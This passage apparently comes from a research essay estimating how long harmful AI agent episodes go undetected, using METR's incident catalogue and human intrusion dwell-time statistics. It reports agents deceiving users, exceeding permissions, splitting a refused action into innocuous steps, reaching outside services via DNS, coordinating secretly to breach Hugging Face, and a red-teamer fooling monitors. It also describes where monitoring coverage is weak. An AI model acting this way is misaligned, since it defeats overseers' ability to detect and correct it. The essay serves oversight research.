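How much the missed episodes matter depends on how harm grows with time undetected. In the earlier example, 95% of episodes are noisy and short and 5% are quiet and long. If a real-time check stops every noisy episode immediately and none of the quiet ones, the number of episodes falls by 95%, but total undetected time falls by only 32%, and the median length of the remaining episodes is 277 days. Total harm falls by 95% if every episode does equal harm, but by only about 1% if harm grows with the square of the time undetected.

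Checking actions one at a time can also miss a pattern that spans several of them. In one case from OpenAI's March account, an agent that had been refused access split a workaround into small steps, none obviously suspicious, before it gave up and followed the rules. A monitor that reads the whole session is more likely to recognise the pattern, but it has to wait until enough steps accumulate.

The Hugging Face break-in is mixed evidence for the view that speed matters most. OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, about a system it had expanded after learning what the agents had done. If it is right, earlier detection would have prevented the breach, which supports the argument for speed. But with more than a day's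 warning, a response within hours would have been fast enough. The problem was that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring elsewhere, which also fits the argument about long-undetected episodes, since it implies that harm will occur where nobody is looking.

### What would count against each side

The disagreement is largely about when the damage happens, which investigators could try to measure by estimating how long each serious incident took to do half of its eventual damage. If the most damaging incidents mostly reach that point within hours, that would be strong evidence against the view that long-undetected episodes cause most of the damage, even if many episodes last for years. If they mostly reach it after weeks or months, a check that works in seconds would still help prevent them, but a review the next day would also prevent most of the damage.

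The estimate will be hardest for the longest episodes. Mandiant reports that skilled intruders clear logs and disguise changes to files, which can make it nearly impossible to tell when they stole data. Undiscovered episodes don't appear in the record at all. A record full of fast, obvious attacks is therefore weak evidence that slow ones are rare.

Real-time checks have a different measurement problem, because a blocked action does no damage to count. A developer could rerun blocked actions in a sealed copy of the system to see what they would have done. If nearly all of them would have done only trivial damage, and later reviews kept finding serious harm that the monitor had let through, the case for putting speed first would be much weaker.

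## The view that AI agents cannot stay hidden as long as people do

Pistillo and colleagues note that some human insiders concealed their actions for decades. An AI agent, however, can leave its developer a written record of nearly everything it read, did and reasoned. Most agents also run for only a short time, and developers replace the underlying models within months. Developers can also test a model in ways that would be impossible with an employee. If these differences matter enough, dwell times for AI agents would have a much lighter tail than those for spies and dishonest staff.

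### Records, short runs and repeated tests

Employers struggle to detect insiders partly because they lack context. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cybersecurity, telling malicious activity from merely unusual activity requires knowing the person's role and current task, the data involved and how the organisation works. Normal behaviour also differs so much between companies that a detector trained on one company's staff rarely works at another. An agent's transcript holds much of this context in one place, including its instructions, the files it opened and the commands it ran.

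The transcript often also includes the agent's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks and could not carry out long chains of reasoning without it. Unlike a person, who can plan in their head, an agent that planned to conceal something for months would probably have to write part of the plan down, where a monitor could read it.

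Stored transcripts also let defenders check the same run more than once. A truly heavy tail requires some episodes that defenders have almost no chance of finding, and rereading old transcripts could raise that chance. The monitor described earlier catches 80% of harmful runs the next day and misses the other 20%, whose transcripts remain in storage. If the developer rereads all stored transcripts every 90 days with an improved monitor that each time catches half of what earlier reviews missed, the mean detection lag is 37 days and only about one episode in 80 goes unnoticed for more than a year.

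Replacing models limits active time rather than detection lag. Anthropic was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and had Claude Mythos 5 by July. If no episode could outlast a model's six months of use, the tail share in the earlier examples would fall from 61% to 29% for the power law and from 64% to 21% for the lognormal. But some models stay in use longer. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to Philadelphia police in July 2026, dates from October 2025. A new model may also misbehave in the same ways as its predecessor, and a flaw that an agent hid in a company's code remains there after the model is replaced.

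AI agents are also easier to test than people. A suspected thief will catch on after an employer leaves cash lying around once or twice, but a model has no memory of earlier attempts, so a developer can put it in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail at a time. If the model takes a harmful action in 1% of runs, 300 runs have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used this method after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of the institute's own tests in July 2026. It replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent.

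Repeated tests work less well if the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its argument that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

Most of the incidents known by mid-2026 fit the view that agents are bad at hiding. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. In June 2026 it contained 44, from three sources:

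- 18 from METR's own tests of models' capabilities, picked as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating;
- 24 from public documents, of which 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post;
- two that companies shared anonymously.

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it believes that most of the 24 public cases happened during real use.

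METR graded each incident on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behaviour within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the incidents within each tier, including seven from its own system card, so the finer scores deserve less weight than the tiers.

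Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if the companies had applied it.

The incidents of the following summer were more serious, but the agents involved also left plenty of evidence. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for METR, Rein (2026) judges that AI systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers. In one case he links to, an OpenAI agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another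 two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

The 44 catalogued incidents show little about the ones that nobody noticed, because an agent that erases the evidence is less likely to end up in a catalogue. If the 44 were a random sample of all incidents, finding none with erased evidence would suggest that such cases make up less than about 7% of the total. But suppose agents successfully erased the evidence in 10% of all incidents, and companies noticed one in 100 of those and half of the rest. A catalogue of 44 noticed incidents would still have a 91% chance of containing no case of erased evidence. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

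### What METR found inside the companies

METR built the catalogue for its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

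It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a priority. The agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, especially where progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at the skills needed to stay hidden for long, which are strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves.

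The agents' motives also seemed short-term. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived users or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces this to training, which rewards agents for convincing people that they have solved a problem. An agent that cheats for this reason has little to gain from staying hidden for another year. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

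The most direct evidence about monitoring came from a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but had planned the attacks in private notes. METR says the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had been able to read those notes. Since current models have to do their difficult planning in writing, METR concluded that these models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

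This is good evidence that a written plan seriously handicaps an agent. A person without that handicap got past the monitors fairly easily, so the defence depended heavily on it.

### Insider access in outsider numbers

Companies restrict outsiders mainly with fixed, automatic rules. For example, nothing that a user types into a social network's box for new posts should let them read a stranger's private messages, and this protection doesn't depend on anyone watching. Their own engineers need much broader access, so companies rely on other people to check them. A second engineer may have to approve a sensitive command, or a colleague may read new code before it goes live.

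AI agents may combine the hard parts of both problems. An agent may need an engineer's access to do an engineer's job, and fixed rules can't fully protect that access. A company may also run far more agents than it has people to check them, much as it has far more users than staff.

Punishment also works differently for AI agents. A company can fire or prosecute a dishonest employee, so a human insider gets few chances to learn how the defences work. Firing one of 100 developers leaves the other 99 working, but if one of 100 agents running on the same model misbehaves, withdrawing the model stops all 100. The company therefore has a strong incentive to patch the problem and keep using the model.

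All this could make agents harder to control than employees without letting them hide for longer. Companies can restrict an agent in ways that few people would tolerate. Most employees would quit if they had to request permission for each of a thousand identical steps, but an agent can work that way indefinitely. Large organisations already try to stop administrators from accessing the systems that log their actions, and could do the same with agents. An agent that can reach only the files for its current task has few places to work unmonitored.

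Companies may not accept the slower work that comes with restricting agents' access. Agents with broad access need less human help, and a company that wants them to complete whole projects may not want them to stop for permission. But most software companies already refuse to give every developer full control of their live systems, even though it would speed up the work.

People also disagree about whether useful agents will need to persist for long periods. Short-lived agents may be able to do most tasks if each new run can read enough background at the start. A harmful plan would then have to survive between runs in a file or message, where defenders could find it. Alternatively, the most valuable work may require lasting memory and a stable identity, because agents without them remain unreliable on long projects. Agents that have both would be more like long-serving employees, with time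 to learn what the monitors miss. The answer may depend on cost as much as on technical limits.

### Records that nobody reads

METR's conclusion about its catalogue depends on companies actually applying the monitoring. Anthropic took at least six months to notice its model's January break-in, even though the transcript existed the whole time.

Coverage was incomplete at both of the companies that have published most about their monitoring. OpenAI's coverage was an estimated 75% to 94% for models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, puts Anthropic's coverage at about half of the text that passes through its agent software. People reviewed only about 50 runs a week.

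Gaps in coverage matter more as monitors improve. If a company monitors 85% of its agents' activity and catches 95% of the harmful episodes there, it misses about 19 of every 100 overall. Fifteen of those are in the activity it doesn't monitor, and they are the most likely to stay undetected for a long time.

A company may not know that it has a gap. According to the same commentary, Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised its past assessment of some chemical and biological risks as a result. That gap concerned misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by agents, but monitoring of agents could fail in the same way. Transcripts from such a period would still exist, and a later search could find the harm, but only if someone realised it was needed.

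Evidence of a fault may also not reach the people who could act on it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, considers vendors whose agents work inside hundreds of client organisations. A fault in the underlying agent would affect all of them, but each client would see only its own anomalies and might dismiss a small one that would be obvious across the whole group. The vendor would have no obligation to disclose the pattern.

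Finally, a record of an agent's actions makes it easier to catch than a person only if the agent can't tamper with that record. Rein argues that developers should treat transcripts as untrusted input and protect the systems that record and display them as critical security infrastructure. Otherwise, reviewers could trust a false account, which would make the agent harder to catch.

### Memory and cooperation between agents

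Short runs can still form one long episode if agents build on each other's work, and agents running at the same time can divide the work between them. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Restrictions on any single run would have done little to limit an attack of that size.

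But cooperation also creates more evidence. Suppose hour-long runs form a chain, one after another, and each has an independent 1% chance of alerting someone. The chain would go undetected for about four days on average, with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting a month. Even a weak monitor would catch it fairly soon, unless the runs shared a blind spot or took place in an unmonitored part of the company.

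Long-running cooperation therefore doesn't refute this view by itself. But it makes the length of a gap in monitoring matter more than how long one agent can hide, because gaps may last much longer than agents do.

### Limits that may not last

In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The argument's first claim was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, broadly the ability to do harm without being noticed.

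METR staff reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were strong. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

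The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Jurkovic and colleagues say Anthropic redacted nothing and that they made minor changes in response to its comments, but their conclusions stayed the same.

How long this view remains true depends on why agents get caught. Better agents may still get caught if the reason is that developers keep good records and read them, but if it is mainly that agents are clumsy, developers' advantage could disappear with a new model. Anthropic itself lists the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes or could change suddenly as models grow. In the spring, METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

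Written reasoning may be the most important thing to watch, since it was decisive in METR's test inside Anthropic. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the institute's tests of unreleased models. If future models can plan a long concealment without writing it down, their transcripts will still record what they did, but monitors will have to infer the purpose from actions alone, as they do with people.

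## How long intruders go undetected, and what the figures leave out

There is far more data on how long human intruders stay hidden than on how long AI agents do, and the intruder data can help show whether dwell times have a heavy tail. Long intrusions are far more common than they would be if the hazard rate were constant, and the longest 6% probably account for more than half of all undetected time. It is still unclear whether the extreme tail follows a power law, partly because the longest intrusions are the most likely to be missing from the data.

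### Mandiant's medians

Mandiant's global median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011 to 146 in 2015, 16 in 2022 and a low of 10 in 2023. It then rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025. For 2015 onwards, Kutscher also gives separate medians for intrusions that the victim's own staff detected and those that the victim learned about from someone else.

| Year | All cases | Detected by the victim's staff | Reported from outside |
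|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 146 days | 56 days | 320 days |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 |

Intrusions that victims learned about from outsiders had usually lasted longer, which makes sense because the victims' own staff had missed them. The exception is intrusions that the attackers themselves revealed, usually with a ransom note, which lasted a median of seven days in 2025.

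The jump in the last column from 11 days to 25 may not be real. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) put the 2024 median at 26 days when an outside organisation raised the alarm and five days when the attackers announced themselves. The later report's figure of 11 days probably combines the two. If its 25 days for 2025 leaves out attackers' announcements, the median for intrusions reported by outside organisations barely changed between 2024 and 2025.

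Differences between kinds of intruder are larger. The median for espionage in 2025 was 122 days, almost nine times the overall figure. The median was the same for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for the regime, and several of them went unnoticed for more than a year. Because these workers are insiders, they are probably the closest to AI agents among Mandiant's cases. The average for BRICKSTORM is longer still, at 393 days, although this is a mean rather than a median.

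### The distribution behind the 14-day median

Kutscher also reports the share of cases in each of six duration bands. The 2025 percentages are all consistent with a sample of 412 cases, in which 24 lasted between one and five years and one lasted longer. The table compares the 2025 percentages with those from the earlier exponential and lognormal examples, which also have a median of 14 days.

| Dwell time | Mandiant, 2018 | Mandiant, 2025 | Exponential | Lognormal, σ = 2 |
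|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week or less | 15% | 41.5% | 29% | 36% |
| 8 to 30 days | 16% | 20.1% | 48% | 28% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 36% | 26.7% | 23% | 25% |
| 6 months to a year | 13% | 5.6% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 1 to 5 years | 18% | 5.8% | almost 0 | 4% |
| 5 years or more | 1% | 0.2% | almost 0 | 0.7% |

The exponential fits very badly. It predicts that about 0.05 of the 412 intrusions would last more than six months, but 48 did. It also predicts too few that end within a week. The lognormal example was made up to illustrate the arithmetic, but it comes surprisingly close. It puts about 10% of cases above six months, and the actual share was 11.6%.

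The bands allow only a rough estimate of the long cases' share of undetected time. Suppose the typical case in each band lasted the geometric mean of the band's limits (about 75 days for the band from 31 days to six months), cases in the first band lasted three days, and the longest case lasted exactly five years. The mean dwell time is then 91 days, more than six times the median, and the 25 cases of over a year make up 57% of all undetected time.

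The longest 6% of cases account for between about 25% and 85% of total dwell time, depending on where each case falls within its band. If dwell times followed an exponential distribution, that share would be 23%. The true share is probably much higher than 25%, because reaching that figure requires nearly every short case to be as long as its band allows and every long case to be as short as possible.

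### Discovery times in public records

Mandiant's figures cover only its own investigations. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, used a public collection of disclosed breaches, the VERIS Community Database. It contained 1,795 incidents of hacking or malware, but only 150 of them had an exact discovery time. The mean discovery time for those 150 was 198 days, and the maximum was six years.

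An exponential distribution with the same mean gives quite different predictions:

share discovered within 20 days = 1 − e^(−20/198) ≈ 10%

expected cases longer than six years = 150 × e^(−2,191/198) ≈ 0.002

| | Database | Exponential with a 198-day mean |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered within 20 days | 23% | 10% |
| Discovered within 60 days | 33% | 26% |
| Discovered within 198 days | 72% | 63% |
| Cases lasting six years or more, out of 150 | 1 | 0.002 |

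Changing the exponential's mean doesn't fix the fit. A shorter mean would produce more early discoveries but make a six-year case even less likely, and a longer mean would do the reverse. The sample has more very short and very long dwell times than an exponential predicts, a pattern that a falling hazard rate or a mixture of easy and hard cases would tend to produce.

Farhang and Grossklags suspected that the recorded start date of the six-year case was actually its discovery date. But even without that case, the exponential distribution fits the data poorly. It would predict about 15 discoveries within 20 days, and the database has 35.

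Xu and Nguyen (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks*, found a similar result in a larger sample of 2,123 breach notices that organisations filed with California's attorney general between 2012 and 2020. The median time from a breach to its identification was 20 days and the mean was 102. The maximum was 3,140 days, or more than eight and a half years, at the insurer Dominion National, where the breach began as early as 2010 and affected 2.9 million patients. An exponential distribution with a mean of 102 days would have a median of 71 days and a standard deviation of 102, but the standard deviation in the California data was 232 days.

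Organisations identified 18% of the California breaches on the day they happened. Xu and Nguyen estimated from their model that 5% of breaches took more than about 457 days to identify in 2019, and more than about 324 days in 2020. They advise insurers to use this 95th percentile instead of the mean, because the mean can lead to severe underestimates of cost.

More than a third of the California notices lacked either the breach date or the identification date. Xu and Nguyen tried three methods of filling in the missing values for 2012 to 2018. The medians ranged from 32 to 51 days and the means from 89 to 124, so even the typical duration depends heavily on assumptions about the missing cases. All three methods gave a mean well above the median.

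### Compromised business accounts

For short AI runs, active time may be a better comparison than dwell time. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts*, Shah, Ho and colleagues (2020) measured something close to active time in Microsoft Office 365 accounts belonging to customers of the security company Barracuda Networks. They used unfamiliar locations and devices to separate each attacker's logins from the account owner's, then measured the time between the attacker's first and last logins.

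"A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts" started with 989 compromised accounts, but most of those with identifiable attacker activity came from only six organisations. To prevent a few large attacks from dominating the results, the analysis used a sample of 159 accounts at 111 organisations. Attackers were active for at least a day in 51% of the sampled accounts and for at least a week in 37%.

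Nearly three quarters of the attackers who lasted a day also lasted a week. If their chance of lasting each further day had stayed at 51%, fewer than 1% would have lasted that long. Shah and colleagues think many of the long cases involved two groups, one that broke into the account and another that bought access to it. In about 31% of the accounts, login locations and internet providers changed substantially after a long gap.

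They also looked at 11 accounts from which attackers sent malicious emails. In seven, three days passed between the attacker's first login and the first phishing email. A one-day review would have been fast enough to prevent those emails, though 11 accounts are too few to reliably estimate how often that is true.

Shah and colleagues examined only a two-month window around the first alert, so their study can't show a tail of active times longer than two months. They also assumed that logins from before that window were the owner's. If an attacker had already been inside for several months, the method could have treated the attacker's logins as part of the owner's normal behaviour.

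The method also missed some careful attackers. It found no attacker logins in 60 compromised accounts, so none of them could enter the sample of 159. Shah and colleagues checked ten of the 60 by hand and found that in six, the attackers had logged in only from places close to where the owner usually logged in.

### Why these figures do not prove a power law

These datasets rule out a single constant hazard rate for all intrusions. They don't show which distribution should replace the exponential, and a mixture of easy and hard cases could produce much the same figures.

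One test for a power law is to plot the survival function with logarithmic scales on both axes. For a power law,

ln S(t) = α ln t₀ − α ln t

so the plot is a straight line whose downward slope is the tail index α. Between any two durations t₁ and t₂,

α = ln(S(t₁)/S(t₂)) / ln(t₂/t₁)

and a true power law gives the same answer for every pair. Mandiant's 2025 bands don't.

| Between | Slope in Mandiant's 2025 data | Slope of the lognormal, σ = 2 |
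|---|---|---|
| 7 and 30 days | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 30 days and 6 months | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 months and 1 year | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 and 5 years | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The slope keeps steepening, much as the lognormal's does. The last figure is weak evidence, because only one case lasted more than five years. If three of the 25 longest cases had lasted that long, the slope would have been 1.3. Investigators are also more likely to miss or misdate a six-year intrusion than a six-week one, which would make the observed curve bend downwards even if the true curve were straight.

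Researchers often test for a power law only above a cut-off, which allows the distribution to have a different shape at short durations. *A Characterization of Cybersecurity Posture from Network Telescope Data* (2016) applies such a test to the timing of internet attacks. The approach is reasonable, but it leaves few cases. The standard error of an estimated tail index α is roughly α/√n, where n is the number of cases above the cut-off. If the cut-off left the longest 15 of the 150 cases in the VERIS database and the estimate were 1.2, the 95% range would run from about 0.6 to 1.8. With an index of 1.8, the longest 5% of cases would account for 26% of total dwell time, while with an index below 1, the mean dwell time would be infinite.

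A plot that looks straight doesn't prove a power law either. *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (2023) examined the time between sightings of digital traces that point to an attack, such as malicious web domains, internet addresses and file fingerprints. The plot looked straight, and the paper concludes that the times follow a power law. But a Weibull distribution also fitted well for domains and internet addresses, and tended to fit better for file fingerprints. A Weibull distribution, whose survival function is e^(−(t/k)^λ), has a heavy tail when λ is below 1, but its mean is always finite.

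Most of these tests also assume that the cases are independent. *Burstiness of Intrusion Detection Process* (2017) found that several large organisations detected infections in bursts, and suggested that this happens because analysts detect infections only once their knowledge passes a threshold. If analysts learn to recognise one backdoor and then find it on many networks, one campaign and one discovery may look like a dozen independent long intrusions. BRICKSTORM may have had this effect on Mandiant's 2025 figures. When fewer of the long cases are independent, standard errors understate the uncertainty in estimates of the tail.

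The distinction between a lognormal and a power law would matter mainly to an insurer or developer that wanted to know how bad the worst case in several decades could be, and the available data aren't enough to determine that.

### Intrusions missing from the data

The most obvious omission is intrusions that nobody ever detects. They could greatly increase total undetected time while barely changing the median. Suppose that for every 100 intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 sample, another five went undetected for five years and then ended when the intruder left. Total undetected time would roughly double, but the median would rise by only two or three days.

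Some very short intrusions are missing too, because a company whose software blocks an attack in the first minute has little reason to hire Mandiant. The 41.5% of cases that Mandiant's clients detected within a week therefore understates how often defenders detect intrusions quickly. Long cases also make up a smaller share of all attacks than of Mandiant's investigations. But adding thousands of one-minute intrusions would hardly change the total time that intruders go undetected.

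Different investigators also see different victims. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases handled between November 2024 and October 2025, 84% of them from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The median dwell time was three days, compared with Mandiant's 14. It was two days for customers whose networks Sophos already monitored and five for those that called in its incident response team (six in cases without ransomware).

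These differences don't show how much the monitoring itself helped. Companies that pay for constant monitoring may also have better security in other ways, and Sophos's monitoring team may hear about small incidents that other companies would never hire an investigator for. Sophos also left out cases whose details its staff could not clarify. If those cases included many old intrusions with little surviving evidence, leaving them out would shorten the tail.

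Missing logs make recorded intrusions look shorter. Mandiant counts from the first evidence of malicious activity, so if the only evidence is in logs that go back 90 days, a 400-day intrusion may appear to have lasted 90. Sophos found that problems with log retention had doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default, and others for only 24 hours. Recording 90 days instead of 400 doesn't change a median of 14 days, but it lowers the mean and hides part of the tail.

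Grouping cases by the year in which they began creates another problem. An intrusion that began six months ago can be in the data only if someone detected it within six months, so recent intrusions always seem to have short dwell times. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, developed a correction for the similar delay between an incident and its public disclosure. If F(a) is the proportion of incidents that become public within a months, then

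corrected count = reported count / F(a)

For example, if 40% of incidents become public within a year, 200 known incidents from a year ago imply about 500 in total. Sangari and Dallal's raw data showed a decline in recent incidents, but the corrected figures showed an increase. When they checked their predictions against the following year's data, some were too low and others too high.

The distribution they fitted doesn't have a heavy tail. It combines an exponential for the 8% to 18% of incidents that organisations discover almost immediately with a bell curve for the rest. This is some evidence against a power law, but they designed the fitting procedure to discourage delays of more than ten years. Disclosure delays also include the time an organisation spends deciding what to announce. As Sangari and Dallal note, existing methods can't correct for delays longer than any yet observed.

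The correction also requires knowing how reporting delays change over time. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) found that delays in American breach reports may not be constant, and that assuming they are can lead to underestimating how many breaches have happened but not yet been reported.

Mandiant groups cases by when it investigated them, which avoids the problem with recent cases. But this method underrepresents long dwell times when intrusions are becoming more common. If the number of new intrusions grows by 30% a year, there were only 46% as many three years ago as there are today, so three-year dwell times will appear less than half as often as they would if the number were steady. The bias could be much larger for AI agents. If their activity tripled every year and their rate of misbehaviour stayed the same, episodes that went undetected for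 two years would appear only a ninth as often as they would if activity were steady.

### Why a falling median need not mean better detection

The median dwell time can rise or fall when the mix of cases changes, even if no customer detects intruders sooner or later than before. According to SecurityBrief UK, Sophos's median once fell from four days to two because the company added its monitored customers to its data. Those customers now make up 69% of its cases, so the overall median mostly reflects them.

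Dwell time can also fall because attackers reveal themselves sooner. If a ransomware group starts encrypting files after five days instead of three weeks, its dwell time falls even if the victim's security team is no better at detecting intruders. In Mandiant's 2025 data, no ransomware case lasted more than a year, while 7% of other cases did. Sophos attributes the short dwell times in its data to both faster attackers and faster detection.

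Ransomware explains little of Mandiant's 14-day median, however. Leaving out the ransomware cases lowers the share of intrusions detected within a week only from 41.5% to 40.5%. Ransomware also can't explain most of the fall in the share of cases lasting more than a year, from 19% of all Mandiant's cases in 2018 to 7% in 2025, because the 2025 figure already excludes it. Improved detection plausibly explains part of that fall, especially as victims' own staff detected intrusions after a median of nine days in 2025, down from 56 in 2015. But the share could also have fallen because the best intruders became so hard to find that fewer of them entered the data.

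Median dwell time and the share of very long intrusions have sometimes moved in opposite directions, so the median alone doesn't show whether long intrusions are becoming more common. Between 2018 and 2019, Mandiant's median fell from 78 days to 56, while the share of cases lasting more than a year rose from 19% to about 21%. Between 2021 and 2022, the median fell from 21 days to 16, while the share lasting more than a year rose from about 8% to 11%. In 2025, the median rose from 11 days to 14, but the share lasting more than six months fell from 13.4% to 11.6%. These changes are small enough that some may be due to chance.

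Mandiant's median fell from 243 days in 2012 to 24 in 2020, but California's breach notices show no such decline. The yearly medians in Xu and Nguyen's data ranged from zero to 37.5 days over that period with no clear trend, and the 2020 median of 21 days was higher than the 2012 median. The notices cover a wider range of incidents than Mandiant's investigations, including accidental exposure of data, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, the fall in Mandiant's median doesn't show that organisations in general became much faster at noticing breaches.

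Median dwell time can rise because detection has improved. If defenders learn to recognise a backdoor and find it on 20 networks where it has been running for two years, those discoveries push up that year's dwell times. Mandiant attributes the rise in 2025 largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers, and the share of espionage groups among the attackers it encountered doubled from 8% to 16%. Those figures could mean that more spies were breaking in or that investigators were getting better at finding the ones already there.

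## Whether damage grows with time undetected

Long episodes can dominate total harm only if damage keeps growing while nobody notices. In ordinary employee fraud, losses rise roughly in proportion to the time undetected. The cost of data breaches rises much more slowly, and at least one of the most damaging American spies did much of his damage in the first two years. Even in fraud, time undetected explains only a small part of why some cases cost far more than others.

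### How the exponent changes the tail

The earlier examples made the harm from an episode proportional to T^β, where T is how long it lasts. Culprits also differ in how much damage they can do in a given time, so the full formula needs a factor c:

H = cT^β

If T follows a power law with minimum t₀ and tail index α, then for a fixed c the chance that harm exceeds h is

P(H > h) = P(T > (h/c)^(1/β)) = (c·t₀^β / h)^(α/β)

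This gives the earlier tail index of α/β for harm. If T is lognormal, then ln H = ln c + β ln T, so harm is also lognormal, with βσ in place of σ. The longest 5% of episodes then account for a fraction Φ(βσ − 1.645) of the harm.

| β | Tail share of harm, lognormal with σ = 2 | Tail index of harm, power law with α = 1.2 | Tail share of harm, same power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 6 | 8% |
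| 0.5 | 26% | 2.4 | 17% |
| 1 | 64% | 1.2 | 61% |
| 1.5 | 91% | 0.8 | Approaches 100% as the sample grows |

The lognormal column matters most because that distribution came close to Mandiant's 2025 dwell times. With durations like those, the longest 5% of intrusions could cause from a tenth to nearly all of the harm, depending on β.

β also has a simple meaning within a single episode. If D(t) is the damage done by time t, then

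β(t) = D′(t) / (D(t)/t)

which is the current rate of damage divided by the average rate so far. An embezzler who takes the same amount every month has a β of 1. If a spy does half as much damage this year as in an average year so far, β is down to ½. A single β for a whole dataset is therefore an average over episodes that may speed up, slow down or do both.

### Why damage levels off or speeds up

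Damage levels off when the culprit runs out of valuable things to take. A spy, for example, can betray each source only once. Damage can also grow more slowly when the culprit is trying to stay hidden. If a bank requires a manager's approval for transfers above $10,000, a careful thief will keep each transfer below that amount.

Damage accumulates faster when the culprit gains more access. Employers promote people they trust, so a dishonest employee who performs well may get control of larger accounts or more sensitive secrets. A developer might likewise give an AI agent more permissions after months without a visible problem.

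Some episodes do no damage for a long time and then a great deal at once. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center's *Insider Threat Study* describes a logic bomb, hidden code that runs at a set time or when a set event occurs. In March 2002 it deleted 10 billion files on more than 1,300 servers at an international financial company, which spent about $3 million on repairs. Finding the code would have prevented all of the damage at any time before it ran but none of it a day later, so a smooth curve describes this kind of harm poorly.

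### Losses in 2,402 employee frauds

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members about frauds they investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people used their jobs to steal from or cheat their employers. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, and the median loss was $104,000.

ACFE gives the median loss for eight ranges of duration. To estimate β, the table below uses an assumed typical duration for each range, close to its midpoint. The last range has no upper limit, so its figure of seven years is a guess.

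| Months undetected | Share of cases | Median loss | Assumed typical duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or less | 33% | $40,000 | 3 months | $13,300 |
| 7 to 12 | 23% | $100,000 | 9.5 | $10,500 |
| 13 to 18 | 9% | $150,000 | 15.5 | $9,700 |
| 19 to 24 | 13% | $168,000 | 21.5 | $7,800 |
| 25 to 36 | 9% | $250,000 | 30.5 | $8,200 |
| 37 to 48 | 4% | $429,000 | 42.5 | $10,100 |
| 49 to 60 | 4% | $800,000 | 54.5 | $14,700 |
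| More than 60 | 5% | $1,115,000 | 84 | $13,300 |

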